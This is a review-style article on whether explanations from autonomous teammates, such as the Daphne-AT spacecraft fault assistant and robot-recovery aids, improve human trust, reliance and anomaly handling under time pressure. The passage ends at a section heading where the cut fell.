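# Do explanations from autonomous teammates improve trust and anomaly handling under time pressure?

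## What an explanation has to achieve when time is short

Human-autonomy teaming is the study of people who share a task with software agents or robots that choose some of their own actions. Researchers have tested these autonomous teammates, mostly in simulation, in spacecraft life support, drone swarms, search and rescue, and firefighting. Teams in these settings must handle anomalies, which are departures from expected operation that need a response, such as a failed sensor, a blocked route, or a drop in oxygen. The teammate can report only its status, or it can also explain why the anomaly is happening and what to do about it. Designers generally hope that the explanation will raise operators' trust and improve their decisions, but either effect can occur without the other. Reading an explanation also takes seconds that an operator under a deadline may not have.

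Suppose the oxygen level in a spacecraft cabin is falling. The monitoring software could show the crew any of these four invented messages.

| Kind of message | Text |
|---|---|
| Status report | Cabin oxygen is below normal and falling. |
| Diagnosis suggestion | Cabin oxygen is below normal and falling. Probable cause: main supply valve stuck closed. |
| Action recommendation | Cabin oxygen is below normal and falling. Open the backup supply valve. |
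| Diagnosis with recommendation | Cabin oxygen is below normal and falling. Probable cause: main supply valve stuck closed. Open the backup supply valve. |

With only the status report, the crew must find both the cause and the remedy. A stuck valve, a leak in the hull and a faulty sensor could all produce the same reading, and each calls for a different response. A diagnosis shortens the search, but only someone who knows the life-support system can work out the repair from it. The recommendation alone is the quickest to carry out and the hardest to check. If the real cause is a leak, the backup valve will feed oxygen into a leaking cabin, and nothing in the message would warn the crew. Giving both the cause and the remedy makes the message longer, but it lets a crew member check the main valve's flow reading before acting.

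An explanation, in the strict sense, gives a reason for an action, a recommendation or a failure. The diagnosis therefore counts as an explanation, but the bare recommendation does not, even though it may be more useful. An actionable explanation gives the operator enough information to prevent an anomaly or reduce its effects. The combined message does this for anyone on board, while the diagnosis alone does it only for a crew member who knows the remedy. All four messages react to a fault that has already happened. A proactive explanation would have warned the crew that the valve was slowing down before the oxygen fell. A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why the software recommends the backup valve rather than oxygen masks.

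### Explanations, displays and the time to read them

A crew can also learn what a system is doing without reading a message, from a panel that continuously shows oxygen pressure, valve positions and the software's current mode. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, calls this real-time view of an AI system's actions display transparency. It distinguishes this from explainability, which means providing the logic and factors behind an action or recommendation in retrospect. Researchers have tested graded levels of transparency, between a bare panel and a full account of the reasoning, with operators of several vehicles.

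In fast-moving situations, the committee expects people to decide mainly from the display. Explanations would contribute mostly by improving the operator's mental model, the working picture of how the system behaves, which would help in some later emergency. The committee expects an explanation to bear directly on the current decision only where people have time to review it. People under high workload generally cannot absorb an extensive explanation, so it belongs in a quieter period before the decision or in a review afterwards.

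This is expert judgement, not an experimental result, and the same chapter reports disagreement about it. Some researchers argue that systems that keep learning will change faster than their operators' mental models, which makes the live display even more important. Others reply that people in demanding military settings are too overloaded to evaluate a system's performance in real time, so transparency has to come in training, briefings and debriefings. The committee left the question for further research.

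The argument against giving explanations under time pressure seems strongest when the explanations are long. It is far less clear for a dozen words about a stuck valve, which take a few seconds to read and might spare the crew a much longer search. Designers can also provide explanations only on demand, as in the hybrid design described in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024), which keeps the ordinary controls on the screen. The operator then has to judge during an emergency whether asking is worth the time.

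### Trust and reliance

The National Academies use John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation where they face uncertainty and are vulnerable. Reliance is the operator's behaviour, meaning what they do with the advice, whatever they think of the adviser. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that trust and reliance can differ in either direction. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever assessing its advice, while someone else may distrust it and have to rely on it anyway, like an astronaut who doubts the diagnosis but opens the backup valve because there is no time to look for a better one.

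More trust is not always better. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) traces this idea to work by Muir in 1987 and applies it to individual decisions. An operator who knows that a system was right in 99% of its tests still does not know whether it is wrong in the present case, or whether this case resembles the test cases at all. The second doubt matters especially in an anomaly, which is by definition a departure from normal operation.

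Operators over-rely on a system when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, is one source of over-reliance. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, leads people to override advice they should have taken. Explanations should help with both by giving people something to check. But an explanation can also reassure people who have not examined it. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations increased the risk of over-reliance even though they contained no meaningful new information.

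### What the usual measures miss

According to the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, the most used questionnaire on trust in automation is one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Five of its twelve statements express distrust ("The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system") and seven express trust or familiarity ("The system is dependable", "I am familiar with the system"). People typically rate each statement from 1 to 7. Researchers can reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve into one score.

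Jian and colleagues' trust scale has long been used despite limited testing. According to an expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), they tested single words, did not report how they turned the words into statements, and may never have tested the statements. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the scale skews answers toward the positive end. By then, at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. Jian's team had also treated trust and distrust as opposites on a single dimension. The data in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) fit two separate factors much better, so a single average can hide the fact that an operator is both confident and wary. According to *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024), Jian's scale and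 a scale built on Lee and See's theory do not measure the same thing. This is a problem because researchers often define trust in Lee and See's words but measure it with Jian's scale.

Later work is more favourable to the scale in one respect. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave 270 people a short written story about a self-driving car, a virtual shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. Scores were clearly higher after good performances for all three products, and they predicted whether people said they would use the product. But saying this after reading a story is different from relying on a machine in an emergency. McGrath and colleagues add that answering twelve questions interrupts the work, so researchers usually ask them only at the end of a task; their three-item version is meant for repeated use.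 A rating given at the end is also affected by the outcome of the task. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did a memory test with an automated aid and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. When the aid failed, trust fell more if the trial ended badly than if it ended well.

The standard measure of mental workload, or how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up, is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After the task, people rate it on subscales that include mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort. These ratings are only weakly related to trust. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* found no correlation above 0.25 between any of these four subscales and trust or distrust. NASA-TLX has a weakness for work under time pressure, because each rating covers the whole task and ten seconds of very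 high workload in a calm half hour may not show in the score. A low score is also ambiguous, because an operator who has stopped checking the advice will find the work easy too.

Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which the National Academies use, has three levels: perceiving the elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. In the cabin, a crew member at level 1 sees that the oxygen reading is dropping, at level 2 understands that the supply valve has stuck, and at level 3 foresees that the air will become dangerous in, say, twelve minutes. A status report helps with level 1 and a diagnosis with level 2, but none of the four messages in the table gives the crew the level 3 projection.

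Two techniques for measuring situation awareness dominate. Salmon et al., in *Situation awareness measurement*, attribute the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) to Taylor in 1990 and the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to Endsley in 1995. With SART, operators rate their own awareness after the task. With SAGAT, the experimenter freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments, asks operators what is happening and what will happen next, and scores their answers against the truth. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, finds much stronger evidence for SAGAT. SART scores mostly do not correlate with SAGAT scores, perhaps because people who try to rate their own awareness instead rate their confidence and workload. This matters for explanations because a fluent but wrong diagnosis could raise an operator's confidence while lowering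 their awareness. SAGAT's drawback is that each freeze relieves some of the time pressure that the experiment is supposed to create.

Awareness and workload are related but need to be measured separately. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, their awareness fell by about 20% as their workload rose.

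The remaining measures are the number of correct responses and the time people take to make them. These come closest to what people want from a teammate, but on their own they do not show how a result came about. An operator who follows every recommendation of a system that is right 90% of the time also scores 90%, without using any judgement. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that 16 used decision accuracy; others counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. None of these counts separates good reliance from bad. More informative measures require people to answer before they see the advice. Researchers can then calculate how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 studies had people decide in two or more steps like this. The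 procedure is less suited to emergencies such as a falling oxygen level, when nobody has time to decide twice, than to unhurried decisions.

Response times need the same caution. A fast response may come from quick understanding or from no checking at all, and the average can be acceptable even when a few responses arrive too late to be of any use.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how an explanation can raise reliance without improving decisions. The numbers here are illustrative and come from no experiment. Let *r* be the share of the system's advice that is right. The operator accepts right advice at rate *a* and wrong advice at rate *b*. After rejecting advice, the operator finds the correct response unaided with probability *h*. Then

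share correct = *r·a* + *r*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)*h*

The first term covers right advice that the operator accepts. The second covers right advice that the operator rejects but still finds the answer, and the third covers wrong advice that the operator rejects before finding the answer. Wrong advice that the operator accepts adds nothing. The three cases compared below use *h* = 0.5.

| Case | *a* | *b* | Share correct, *r* = 0.8 | Share correct, *r* = 0.5 |
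|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with no explanation | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Explanation that persuades regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Explanation that helps tell right from wrong | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

The persuasive explanation helps with a good system and hurts with a poor one. In general, an explanation that raises *a* by Δ*a* and *b* by Δ*b* raises the share correct when *r*(1 − *h*)Δ*a* is larger than (1 − *r*)*h*Δ*b*. For the persuasive explanation in the table, the system must be right more than two thirds of the time. The effect also depends on the operator's skill. With the reliable system (*r* = 0.8) and an expert who succeeds unaided 80% of the time, persuasion lowers the share correct from 0.83 to 0.80, because the expert abandons good answers. The explanation that helps people discriminate does better in all of these cases. A trust questionnaire might not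 distinguish it from the persuasive one, since operators could rate both systems highly.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the persuasive case. In it, 320 people judged from a table of facts whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and some also read the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People who read the neutral explanation followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction, but accuracy did not measurably change in any group. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because much of the added reliance fell on wrong predictions. The model was right in only about 67 to 76%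 of a sample of such cases, so people had little to gain from following it more closely. The participants were online volunteers who faced no emergency or deadline, which limits how far the result carries over to a spacecraft. But the extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though response times were measured only from the moment the whole text had appeared.

Under a deadline, such delays can cancel the benefit of an explanation. If the system is right 80% of the time and reading the explanation makes 6% of decisions too late to use, the persuasive explanation falls from 0.77 to about 0.72, just below the 0.73 that operators reach with no explanation. The discriminating explanation falls from 0.83 to 0.78, which is still better than no explanation. It would lose that advantage only if it delayed about 12% of decisions past the deadline.

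Time pressure probably also shifts *a* and *b*. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as evidence that people lean more on external tools when hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, a score for reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. If hurried people accept more advice, both right and wrong, an explanation helps only if they can check it within seconds.

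Advice without a reason can also cause delays, because operators may spend time looking for the cause themselves. If that makes 10% of their decisions too late, their 0.73 drops to about 0.66, and even the persuasive explanation, with 6% of decisions late, again does better.

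## Spacecraft life-support faults: diagnoses with and without explanations

Researchers at Texas A&M University have built an assistant for faults much like the stuck valve in the invented cabin, and have tested it on students and on professional crews in a NASA habitat. The case for such an assistant is that crews far from Earth can't get quick help from mission control. A crew on the International Space Station can discuss a fault with mission control almost without delay. On a Mars mission, a question and its answer could take up to 45 minutes, says Daniel Selva, the aerospace engineer who leads the project, in a podcast interview (TWiT, *This Week in Space 175 Transcript*, 2025). If engineers on Earth need to ask one question before advising, the crew could wait up to an hour and a half. *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025) describes this loss of real-time troubleshooting help as unavoidable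 on crewed Mars missions.

Selva's group began work on Daphne-AT, an on-screen software assistant, in 2018. Selva calls it a testbed for studying how people work with such an agent, and the group did not try to make it the most advanced AI available. Daphne-AT is a teammate only in a modest sense, since it determines on its own when to raise an alarm and which cause to propose, but the crew carries out every repair.

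### From alarm to repair

Daphne-AT continuously receives readings from the life-support system, such as the concentrations of oxygen, carbon dioxide and trace contaminants. It alerts the crew when a reading is outside its normal range, according to the university's news site, Texas A&M Engineering. In the experiments, the readings came from a NASA program that simulates a habitat, so the researchers could introduce faults without endangering anyone.

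For diagnosis and repair, the software relies on a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) describes a graph with several hundred nodes and relations, drawn largely from NASA's procedures for the habitat. Its three main types of item are components, the anomalies that affect them, and the procedures that resolve those anomalies.

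One fault in the experiments was a failure of the carbon dioxide removal assembly, which takes exhaled carbon dioxide out of the cabin air. When carbon dioxide rises past its upper limit, Daphne-AT raises an alarm that reports only the status. The software then compares the readings with the fault signatures in its graph, which are the patterns of high and low readings that each fault typically produces. High carbon dioxide together with low oxygen and high humidity points to the removal assembly. The graph links that fault to a repair procedure, which Daphne-AT displays and a crew member carries out at the equipment. The crew can also ask questions, which the software answers mostly by querying the same graph. Early versions matched questions to templates, but a language model now handles the wording. Selva says that confining the answers to the graph helps control hallucinations, the false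 statements that language models sometimes produce.

A signature does not always identify a single cause. In *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues give the example of readings that fit both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. The baseline version of Daphne-AT could not take in crew observations, so a crew member who found the filter clean could not enter that finding, and the software would keep proposing the same diagnosis. The group therefore planned a version that would prompt the crew to inspect the filter and would revise its diagnosis based on what they found.

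Even the baseline version gives the crew both a probable cause and a remedy, like the longest of the four invented messages about the oxygen supply. So when the Texas A&M group compares Daphne-AT with and without explanations, participants in both conditions get a diagnosis. The explanation adds a reason to believe it, as in this invented example: "Carbon dioxide and humidity are high and oxygen is low, which fits a failed removal assembly." The reader can check those three readings in a few seconds. But this comparison is narrower than one between a bare status report and an explanation, and it doesn't measure how much a diagnosis helps a crew that would otherwise have none. The group's earlier experiments with and without the assistant are more informative on that question.

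### Students with and without the assistant

Selva and colleagues began with a pilot study of five people. They had prepared 18 scenarios in which one or more components failed, and a 3D computer model of the habitat that let participants handle the equipment. After two hours of training, each person tried to solve four anomalies with Daphne-AT and four without it. The assistant seemed to help them resolve more anomalies and to reduce their workload.

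Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022) describe the main laboratory experiment in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*. The 12 participants were about 25 years old on average and had a background in science or engineering. Each faced ten anomalies of varying complexity, five with the assistant and five without. When they worked without it, they had a manual of about ten pages that described the equipment, the typical anomalies and their remedies.

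| Measure | With Daphne-AT | Without Daphne-AT | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of five | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Mental workload (NASA-TLX) | 45.53 ± 6.67 | 65.97 ± 4.81 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness (SART) | 5.19 ± 0.56 | 4.41 ± 0.71 | 0.052 |

Participants resolved 82% of the anomalies with Daphne-AT and 54% without it, and they rated their workload about 20 points lower with it. The *p*-value for each result is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. If these *p*-values come from paired *t*-tests, each corresponds to an average change about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is very large. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overstate its size, so the true effects may well be smaller.

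*Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the experiment, reports that participants were also faster. The conference abstract had called the improvement in situation awareness marginal, but the article treats the total SART score as unchanged and reports gains on two of its components, with better understanding and lower demand on attention. The usual SART total is the person's understanding minus the difference between the attention the task demands and the attention the person has available. If understanding rose and demand fell while the total hardly changed, participants may also have reported giving the task less attention. That would be sensible with a reliable assistant but dangerous with an unreliable one. With 12 people, the total may also be too noisy to show a real improvement.

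In *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, Josan (2024) reports that more than 70% of participants considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy on Jian's scale. The average trust score was 30.67, with a standard error of 2.83. Josan does not explain the scoring in the abstract, but 30.67 cannot be an average of ratings from 1 to 7. If it is the sum of all twelve ratings, it would be low, since the possible range is 12 to 84. If it is the sum of the seven trust ratings minus the sum of the five distrust ratings, it would be high, since the possible range is −28 to 44, and this fits better with the 70%. The score is therefore safer to use for comparing groups than for judging how much participants trusted the software.

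Daphne-AT was also easy to trust. Selva told TWiT that it "pretty much always provided the right answer" and that the group did not vary its accuracy in these studies. The results therefore don't show whether people would catch a mistake. They also can't separate the value of the diagnosis from the time participants saved by not searching a manual.

### Adding reasons to the diagnosis

*Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, had participants work through simulated anomalies in two sessions. Daphne-AT gave a diagnosis and a recommendation in both sessions, but explained the diagnosis in only one. The researchers measured trust, performance, workload and situation awareness. They reasoned that an accurate diagnosis is of little use if the crew does not act on it, and that an explanation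 might make the crew more willing to follow it. This reasoning suggests that explanations could increase reliance, but not necessarily that they would improve decisions.

Telling the two apart requires an assistant that makes mistakes. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) used one in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, randomly assigning 30 people to an agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone completed one session with explanations and one without. The researchers counted the anomalies that participants diagnosed correctly, timed the diagnoses, and used questionnaires to measure trust, workload, situation awareness and participants' confidence in their own answers.

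Participants performed better in the sessions with explanations. In questionnaires they also reported more trust, better situation awareness and more confidence. The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust or situation awareness.

The performance result is the most direct evidence from the Texas A&M work that explanations help people diagnose faults under time pressure. It combines the number of correct diagnoses with the time taken to reach them, and one can improve while the other worsens. Someone who reads an explanation and then checks the readings may take longer on each fault but diagnose more of them correctly. Both measures would matter to the crew with twelve minutes of safe air, whereas a crew with hours to spare would only need the diagnoses to be correct.

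The trust result looks like a failure of calibration, because people with the least accurate agent should have trusted it least if trust followed reliability. But the experiment was poorly suited to detecting such a difference, with only about ten people at each accuracy level. By a standard power calculation, a comparison between two groups of ten has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. Josan's standard error implies a standard deviation of about 10 points for trust in the earlier laboratory study. If trust varied as much here and was scored the same way, average scores would have had to differ by about 13 points to reach that 80% chance. A difference of 8 points, which most researchers would call large, would be missed about six times in ten. The comparison between explained and unexplained sessions is much more sensitive, because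 all 30 people took part in both and serve as their own baselines. The design may therefore partly explain why the experiment found that explanations affected trust but accuracy did not.

Sample size probably does not fully explain the result, because accuracy did affect three other measures in the same small groups. The effect on performance is unsurprising, since people who follow wrong advice give wrong answers. The effect on confidence is more interesting because it suggests that participants noticed some difference in how well things were going but did not reflect it in their ratings of the agent. They may have blamed the difficulty of the faults. Each participant also worked with an agent at only one level of accuracy and had no better or worse agent to compare it with.

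Trust may still have responded to individual mistakes. Selva told TWiT that in later studies, where the group varied Daphne-AT's accuracy, trust rose and fell depending on whether the agent was right. This agrees with the memory experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, where ratings after each trial fell when the aid failed. A person's trust could drop after a wrong diagnosis and recover after the next correct one, so a questionnaire at the end of the session could show about the same trust as with a better agent.

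It is also unclear whether explanations helped people reject wrong diagnoses or just made them accept more diagnoses, right or wrong. Either could raise average performance. The formula from the worked example shows this if we assume that the three groups' agents were right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. These accuracies are invented, as are the acceptance rates, which are the same as before. We again assume that the operator finds the answer alone half the time, close to the 54% that the students managed with only a manual.

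| Accuracy of advice | No explanation | Explanation that persuades regardless | Explanation that helps tell right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Both kinds of explanation raise the average share of correct answers. The persuasive kind slightly lowers that share for the group with the least accurate agent, whereas the kind that helps people tell right diagnoses from wrong ones raises it by 0.10 at every level of agent accuracy. The two kinds therefore differ in whether the benefit shrinks, or turns into a loss, as the agent becomes less accurate. With ten people at each level, only a large change would be detectable. A better test would record each participant's own diagnosis before showing the agent's.

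Explanations raised trust on average across all three groups, but that may not have been an improvement for everyone. If they also raised trust in the least accurate agent, people in that group came to trust it more even though it was no more reliable. Better calibration would have required them to trust it less.

### When the diagnosis itself is uncertain

The group's next experiment examined an agent that tells the crew it is unsure, rather than one that is wrong without warning (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*). Participants again diagnosed simulated spacecraft anomalies in two sessions. In one session, Daphne gave Basic explanations, which described the likelihood of a diagnosis in qualitative terms. In the other, it gave Advanced explanations, with numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Each session had a balanced mix of high-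 and low-uncertainty scenarios.

High uncertainty significantly worsened results across measures of performance, trust, reliance, satisfaction and confidence. The Advanced explanations were particularly effective at improving performance when uncertainty was high.

The clogged filter and the faulty sensor illustrate why. If the software gives the filter a 95% probability, "very likely" tells the crew almost everything they need, and a paragraph of justification only takes up time. If it gives the filter 55% and the sensor 45%, calling one "likely" and the other "possible" would hide how close they are, and a hurried crew member might replace the filter and assume the fault is fixed. The percentages make clear that the crew has to choose between two plausible causes. A justification can then show them how, by identifying the evidence that fits both causes and the evidence that would distinguish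 them.

An inspection can be worth a great deal in such a case. Assume, again with invented numbers, that a filter looks dirty 90% of the time if it is the cause and 10% of the time if the sensor is. The crew member looks and finds it dirty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the filter is to blame becomes

(0.55 × 0.9) / (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1) ≈ 0.92

If the filter looks clean, the same calculation puts the probability that it is the cause at about 12%, and the crew should turn to the sensor. Inspecting the filter has turned a nearly even choice into a fairly safe one. If the starting probability were 95%, a dirty filter would only confirm what the crew already believed, and a clean one would still leave the filter as the more probable cause, at about 68%.

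This is an interpretation, because the experiment does not isolate the mechanism. The Advanced and Basic versions differed in both numbers and justifications, so either could have produced the benefit. I would expect the justifications to matter more, because a number reveals a close call but does not help anyone resolve it. Testing this would require a version with numbers alone. Both versions also contained some explanation, so the experiment compared less detailed explanations with more detailed ones.

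Participants trusted and relied on the agent less when its uncertainty was high, as people should when an agent presents a diagnosis as weak. This is closer to calibrated trust than anything in the 2025 experiment, where each participant saw only one level of accuracy and had to discover it from the agent's mistakes. In this study, the agent stated its uncertainty in the message, and everyone saw both weak and strong diagnoses.

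The extra detail still takes time to read. Selva told TWiT that the group keeps testing how much to display, because crews need some explanation but can also be overloaded with information. The uncertainty experiment suggests that a reasonable compromise would be to show a short message when one cause is clearly the most likely, and the numbers and reasons when two causes are almost equally likely, though it did not test this approach.

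Other researchers have started to build the inspection step into the software. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes a prototype that sends a crew member or a robot to gather specific evidence when a diagnosis is unresolved. It then revises its hypotheses and leaves the crew to authorise the response. The display keeps observations, inferences and actions separate. So far the work has shown that the parts function together, but studies in a simulated habitat have yet to test the prototype's effects on diagnosis, workload and trust.

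### Four missions in NASA's HERA habitat

The Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, comes closer to the conditions of a crew that has lived with its equipment for weeks than a two-hour laboratory session with students does. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* describes how four people live there for 45 days with controlled and limited contact with the outside world. The Texas A&M group took Daphne-AT into HERA's Campaign 6, which had four missions and 16 crew members in all. The crew members were professionals, including engineers, pilots and nurses.

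*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the study design. Each crew member first worked alone on six scenarios, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The four then worked together on six scenarios that were more complex, again three with Daphne-AT and three without. The researchers recorded how far the crew resolved each anomaly and how long it took, and used questionnaires to measure workload, situation awareness and trust. If every session went ahead as planned, the campaign produced 96 individual attempts but only 24 group attempts, 12 with Daphne-AT and 12 without.

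The HERA missions did not vary explanations. Crews used the baseline version of Daphne-AT or worked without it, and Selva and colleagues left the effects of explanations to later laboratory experiments. The results therefore bear on whether experienced people benefit from a diagnosis and a procedure, but cannot show whether they benefit from explanations. Selva and colleagues also had to abandon the speech interface at HERA, where echoes in the habitat probably made speech recognition worse, although crew members with their hands on the hardware needed a way to call the assistant without touching anything.

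Early in 2022, after the first mission, Selva and colleagues wrote that all results so far showed significant improvements with Daphne-AT. But in later accounts, Texas A&M Engineering reported that the assistant did not significantly affect how long HERA participants took to resolve anomalies, and Selva told TWiT that the clear benefit in the laboratory did not appear in HERA. The university's article reports eight crews of four, while Josan reports four missions, possibly because the article includes a second HERA study that Selva mentions.

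Selva's preferred explanation is the reference material the crews used when they worked without Daphne-AT. The students had a ten-page manual, while HERA crews had a one-page emergency chart, modelled on those of real space operations, that lists each anomaly with its signature and procedure. For a familiar fault, the chart serves much the same purpose as the assistant's knowledge graph, and a trained person may find the right row faster than they can consult the software. Without Daphne-AT, the students left an average of 2.3 of five anomalies unresolved. With it, they resolved 1.4 more, but a crew that already resolves nearly every anomaly from a chart has little room to improve.

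Training worked in the same direction. HERA crews had 45 days to learn the equipment and met more anomalies, and *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) classes them as experts and the students as novices. But the crews differed from the students in experience, training and the quality of their chart at once. The group could separate these factors by giving students the one-page chart, which would be easy, or by giving a HERA crew the long manual. The lack of a significant effect also doesn't rule out a modest one, which 16 people would be too few to detect.

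Distrust does not seem to account for the difference. According to Josan, trust averaged 25.95 in the individual HERA sessions, 30.60 in the group sessions and 30.67 in the laboratory. The gap between the individual sessions and the laboratory is only slightly larger than its standard error, and Selva saw no significant difference between the two populations. Working together could explain the higher score in the group sessions, but those sessions also came later, and Selva found that trust tended to grow with use. Trust varied more between individuals. A couple of commercial pilots were reluctant to use the assistant, and Selva recalls that at least one was the mission commander, who felt responsible and wanted to keep control.

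Selva expects assistants like Daphne-AT to be most useful for complex or unknown faults, where no row of a chart applies. The group added some cascading failures, in which one subsystem brings down another, and some simultaneous ones. Software that can follow many readings at once may have an advantage with these faults. An entirely unknown fault is harder, because Daphne-AT diagnoses by matching readings to signatures that people have entered in its graph. The crew would then need to know that the match is poor, which a diagnosis alone would not show. If they could see which readings fit the proposed cause and which did not, they would have a reason to keep looking.

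## Robot failures: naming the cause, the remedy or both

The baseline version of Daphne-AT gave crews a diagnosis and a repair procedure together, so the spacecraft experiments can't show which helps more. Robotics researchers have tested them separately. A delivery or warehouse robot that gets stuck rarely has an expert beside it, and it may depend on a remote operator in something like a call centre. *A Tale of Two Suggestions* (Banerjee, Gombolay and Chernova, 2020) tested whether that operator's screen should show what is wrong, what to do next, both or neither.

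### One failure, step by step

Banerjee and colleagues recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most were novices, and 166 interacted with a robot at most three times a year. Each participant guided a Fetch robot, which has wheels and one arm, through a mock apartment. The goal was always to get the robot to the couch holding a cup. Participants believed they were controlling the robot live, but each click played one of 285 prerecorded videos.

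Every participant faced one of four failures. In the first, the cup was on the dining table when the robot expected it on the kitchen counter. In the second, the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong, so a command to go to one place sent it to another. In the third, a jug hid the cup. In the fourth and hardest, the cup was in the wrong place, behind the jug and under a bowl. The shortest recoveries took three, four, four and seven actions, respectively.

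If the jug is hiding the cup, the participant sees a counter with no cup on it, much as they would if the cup were somewhere else. At each step the participant can mark a diagnosis from a list of 11 and must choose an action from a list of 17. Six of the diagnoses and four of the actions are decoys, such as restarting the camera. The quickest recovery is presumably to pick up the jug, put it down out of the way, pick up the cup and drive to the couch.

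A participant with diagnosis suggestions sees stars beside three of the diagnoses, with more stars for the more likely ones. The participant learns from the right diagnosis that the cup is hidden, but still has to work out the four actions. A participant with action recommendations sees stars beside three actions, with the most beside the best next step, and can click on that step without knowing what is wrong.

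The advice was 100%, 90% or 80% accurate, with errors at fixed points. In the 90% groups, the second and twelfth sets of suggestions were wrong. In the 80% groups, the fifth and fifteenth were wrong as well. By the second move, the robot in this example is holding the jug. The correct suggestion is to put it down, but the screen might instead star three other actions, such as driving to the dining table. A participant who agrees sends the jug on a pointless trip. The advice is good again from the third move.

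The experiment had ten conditions with 20 people in each: three kinds of aid at three levels of accuracy, plus a group with no aid. Participants could take up to 20 actions and had no time limit, so the experiment tests the content of advice without time pressure.

### Recommendations fixed more failures

Action recommendations raised the share of people who got the cup to the couch. Compared with no aid, they multiplied the odds of success by about 6.6, or by about 4.8 when diagnoses accompanied them. In a hypothetical case where 70% of people would succeed unaided, the rate would rise to roughly 94% with recommendations alone and 92% with both. The estimates are imprecise, with an 89% interval of 1.3 to 29 for the odds multiplier of recommendations alone. Banerjee and colleagues put the probability that the effect is positive at 97.2% for recommendations alone and 96.2% for the combination,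 which correspond to conventional *p*-values of about 0.06 and 0.08.

Diagnosis suggestions alone did not clearly help people resolve more failures. They did help people choose a correct diagnosis, which the median participant did 86% of the time with fully accurate suggestions and 59% of the time with 80% accurate ones. But in both groups the median participant chose the best available action only half the time, compared with 76% for people with fully accurate recommendations. Even when they knew the cup was hidden, many novices were apparently unsure what to do about it.

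Group success rates ranged from 0.6 with diagnoses at 90% accuracy to 1.0 with recommendations at 100% accuracy. The perfect score shows that these novices were willing to follow good advice, but not that they understood the robot, because anyone who always clicked on the top recommendation would have resolved any of the four failures in the fewest possible steps.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that a recovery screen should show both diagnoses and recommendations. In their main result, adding diagnoses to recommendations did not measurably raise the success rate further, so the case for showing both is based mostly on what happened when the advice was wrong.

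### Whether a diagnosis protects against bad recommendations

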